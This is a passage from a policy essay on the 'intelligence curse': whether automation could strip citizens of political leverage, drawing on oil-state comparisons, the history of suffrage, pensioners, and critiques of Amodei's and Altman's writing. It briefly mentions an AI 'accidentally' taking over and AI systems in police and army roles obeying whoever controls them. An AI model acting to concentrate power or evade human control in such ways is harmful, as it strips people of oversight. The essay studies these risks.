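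The resource curse does not affect all oil states equally. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the early 1970s and later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources under long-lasting autocrats. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. A state can therefore treat its people well even when it does not depend on their taxes.

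The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by how much rulers feared revolt. On this account, Omanis had leverage that did not come from their work, and they used it to gain hospitals and schools but not control of the government. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long in an age of AI surveillance and cheap drones. If they are right, a government could be generous for decades and then stop, and its people would have no way to object.

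Norway is the best example for the other side. Its public fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than half a century before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove that institutions made the difference. That is a good objection, but Drago and Laine cite a broader study that is more persuasive. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

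Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil wealth. That should give people in established democracies some hope, because their institutions would also predate the wealth from AI. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still needs its workers, so its example shows only that democracy can survive when the state has a large income that doesn't come from their work.

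AI may also differ from oil in a helpful way, because several companies can build similar models and undercut one another's prices, whereas an oil field stays under one country's control. If competition kept AI cheap, much of the wealth could reach customers, and governments would not be able to fund themselves from the profits of a few companies. The resource curse would then be a poor guide to how states raise money. People could still lose the leverage that comes from being needed, because cheap AI would replace them even faster.

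### Why rulers once needed citizens

Oil states show what can happen when a government has another source of money. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a paper from the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, reviews research on the history of democracy to explain why rulers ever shared power. It finds three main reasons: greater equality made voting less threatening to the rich, states needed mass armies, and industry needed educated workers.

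Governments raised large armies more easily when they gave soldiers political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded the vote in return. Automation could weaken all of these reasons to grant political rights. Drones would reduce the need for soldiers, AI would reduce the need for skilled workers, and inequality would give the rich more to lose from democracy.

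The last of these could reinforce itself. Suppose the owners of AI receive 60% of a country's income and voters would reduce that to 40%, so the owners stand to lose 20 percentage points. If their share rises to 90% and voters would still reduce it to 40%, they stand to lose 50. They then have more reason to fight taxes, and each success raises their share further. This is close to the fifth test, although it covers only the economy and the state. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, adds that institutions weakened in this way would be even less able to redistribute wealth. For the rich, letting everyone vote could become "a purely costly endeavor without any associated benefits".

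In the 2026 paper, von Knebel suggests that elites might still provide basic services to keep the public content, as the Gulf monarchies do. Such autocracies "might actually turn out to be the most stable ones", because they would also have popular support. If so, income is not a complete remedy, since people could receive every payment that Amodei or OpenAI has proposed and still have no say in how they are governed.

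The historical argument has weaknesses, though. Von Knebel looks mainly at democracies that rulers introduced or helped introduce, and largely leaves out revolutions, so the cases are likely to show that sharing power suited the rulers. Von Knebel also acknowledges that modern democracies are too few and too recent for firm generalisations.

People can also keep a right after the original reason for it has gone. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when young men were being sent to Vietnam and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The country ended conscription two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Many European countries later also ended conscription and remained democracies. These governments still needed young people as workers and taxpayers, so the examples show only that a right can outlast one of its causes.

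People can also be needed and still lack influence. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. In several Gulf states today, foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote, while citizens receive generous benefits even though their work matters much less to the economy. An employer can need workers as a group and still control them if they cannot organise, leave or appeal to a court. Some of the influence that Amodei attributes to economic leverage therefore comes from legal rights.

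### What pensioners can show

Pensioners keep their influence without working, which suggests that influence doesn't come only from being economically needed. They vote more reliably than young people, and many own homes or have savings. A whole population without work could in principle keep those advantages, but it would lose the other protections pensioners have. Their working children would have to support them if the state did not, and younger voters expect to need a pension themselves. Most important, pensioners live among people the government still needs. If it stopped paying pensions, it would face angry workers, police officers and soldiers with elderly parents.

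In a fully automated economy, hardly anyone would have work to withhold, so people's protection would depend on voting and on those who enforce the result. A judge can order the government to pay a benefit, and an official can refuse to carry out an unlawful cut, as long as people willing to say no still hold both jobs.

The optimists' case is therefore strongest while humans still staff the courts, the civil service, the police and the army. A minister who wants to ignore an election has to persuade thousands of people to cooperate, and those people depend on the same benefits and laws as everyone else. The case is much weaker if AI systems do these jobs and obey whoever controls them. Amodei's proposed ban on autonomous weapons inside the United States might then do more to preserve people's influence than any of the taxes he proposes, although he presents the ban mainly as a defence against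 tyranny.

thezvi is therefore probably right that money alone would not replace lost leverage, but "any distribution of wealth" is too sweeping. Income and shares could help people defend rights that already have independent protection. They would do little for people who had already lost their votes or their courts.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The share of tax revenue that comes from people's work would be a useful indicator of structural disempowerment. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, mostly from wages. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to figures Drago and Laine use. They suggest that the intelligence curse will have begun when government revenue in such countries starts to look like an oil state's.

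If people's protection depends on their leverage, governments are likely to treat them worse as that share falls, even if total revenue is rising. They might let benefits shrink relative to the economy, make voting harder or ignore popular demands more often. If institutions can protect people who lack leverage, benefits and voting rights are unlikely to weaken, at least in countries with strong courts and competitive elections. To test this, researchers would need to compare countries where the share fell at different speeds, because a single government might cut benefits for many other reasons.

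A fall in job training would be weak evidence that a government had stopped caring about its citizens, since one that still cared might stop preparing people for jobs that no longer existed. Spending on disabled adults or parks would be a better test, because it benefits voters without bringing the state much revenue. Governments pay for such things now, while they need most of their citizens, and the two sides disagree about whether they would continue if that need ended.

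Local governments could provide earlier evidence. Researchers could check whether councils that collect a lot of tax from data centres, as Loudoun County in Virginia does, become less willing to side with residents who complain about noise or power lines. The test would be weak because residents can still vote, move away and rely on state law, but a clear decline in their influence despite those protections would be a warning.

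Decisive evidence may come too late to be useful. Every government still needs most of its people, so nobody can yet observe the situation the two sides disagree about. If the pessimists are right, the clearest proof would be a government that ignored its citizens after they had lost the means to resist. That is a good reason to protect elections, courts and human control of the police while people still have leverage. Protecting them would do little harm if the optimists turned out to be right.

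### Essays written to win policy

A chief executive who wants to change the law has good reasons to leave out the argument that democracy might slowly lose its foundations through nobody's fault. That problem has no agreed remedy, and it is much harder to turn into a bill than a proposal to test models or insure wages.

In January, Amodei wrote that people should discuss AI's risks soberly and avoid "doomerism". He thought warnings that sounded like religion or science fiction had helped cause a political backlash. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and to start with limited rules while they gathered evidence. This approach is poorly suited to structural disempowerment, which has many causes and for which good evidence might appear only late. thezvi, who dislikes the approach, suspects that Amodei is severely limited in what he can say publicly about the links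 between AI companies and government.

Altman's record partly supports the defence. In a live conversation at the Federal Reserve, he described AI "accidentally" taking over, and on a podcast he described a loss that people could not undo. His signed posts from 2025 are much more cheerful. A leader's signed writing may therefore be a poor measure of what he worries about.

But the defence explains less about Amodei, who was willing to write about AI inventing religions and controlling people's every word. Fear of sounding strange cannot be why he gave leverage only one paragraph. In June he wrote a whole section on protecting citizens from the state, and the argument about leverage would have supported his proposals there. It could have shown legislators why human police, secure voting rights and public ownership matter more as people's work loses its value.

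Employees of AI companies can evidently address these questions at length. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) in a personal capacity. The essay, based on a lecture at Harvard, examines how people could keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. Ball expects officials to make much of AI policy during successive emergencies, such as the software flaws that AI systems were uncovering that autumn. Structural disempowerment may never produce such an emergency, so officials who wait for one could easily miss the problem.
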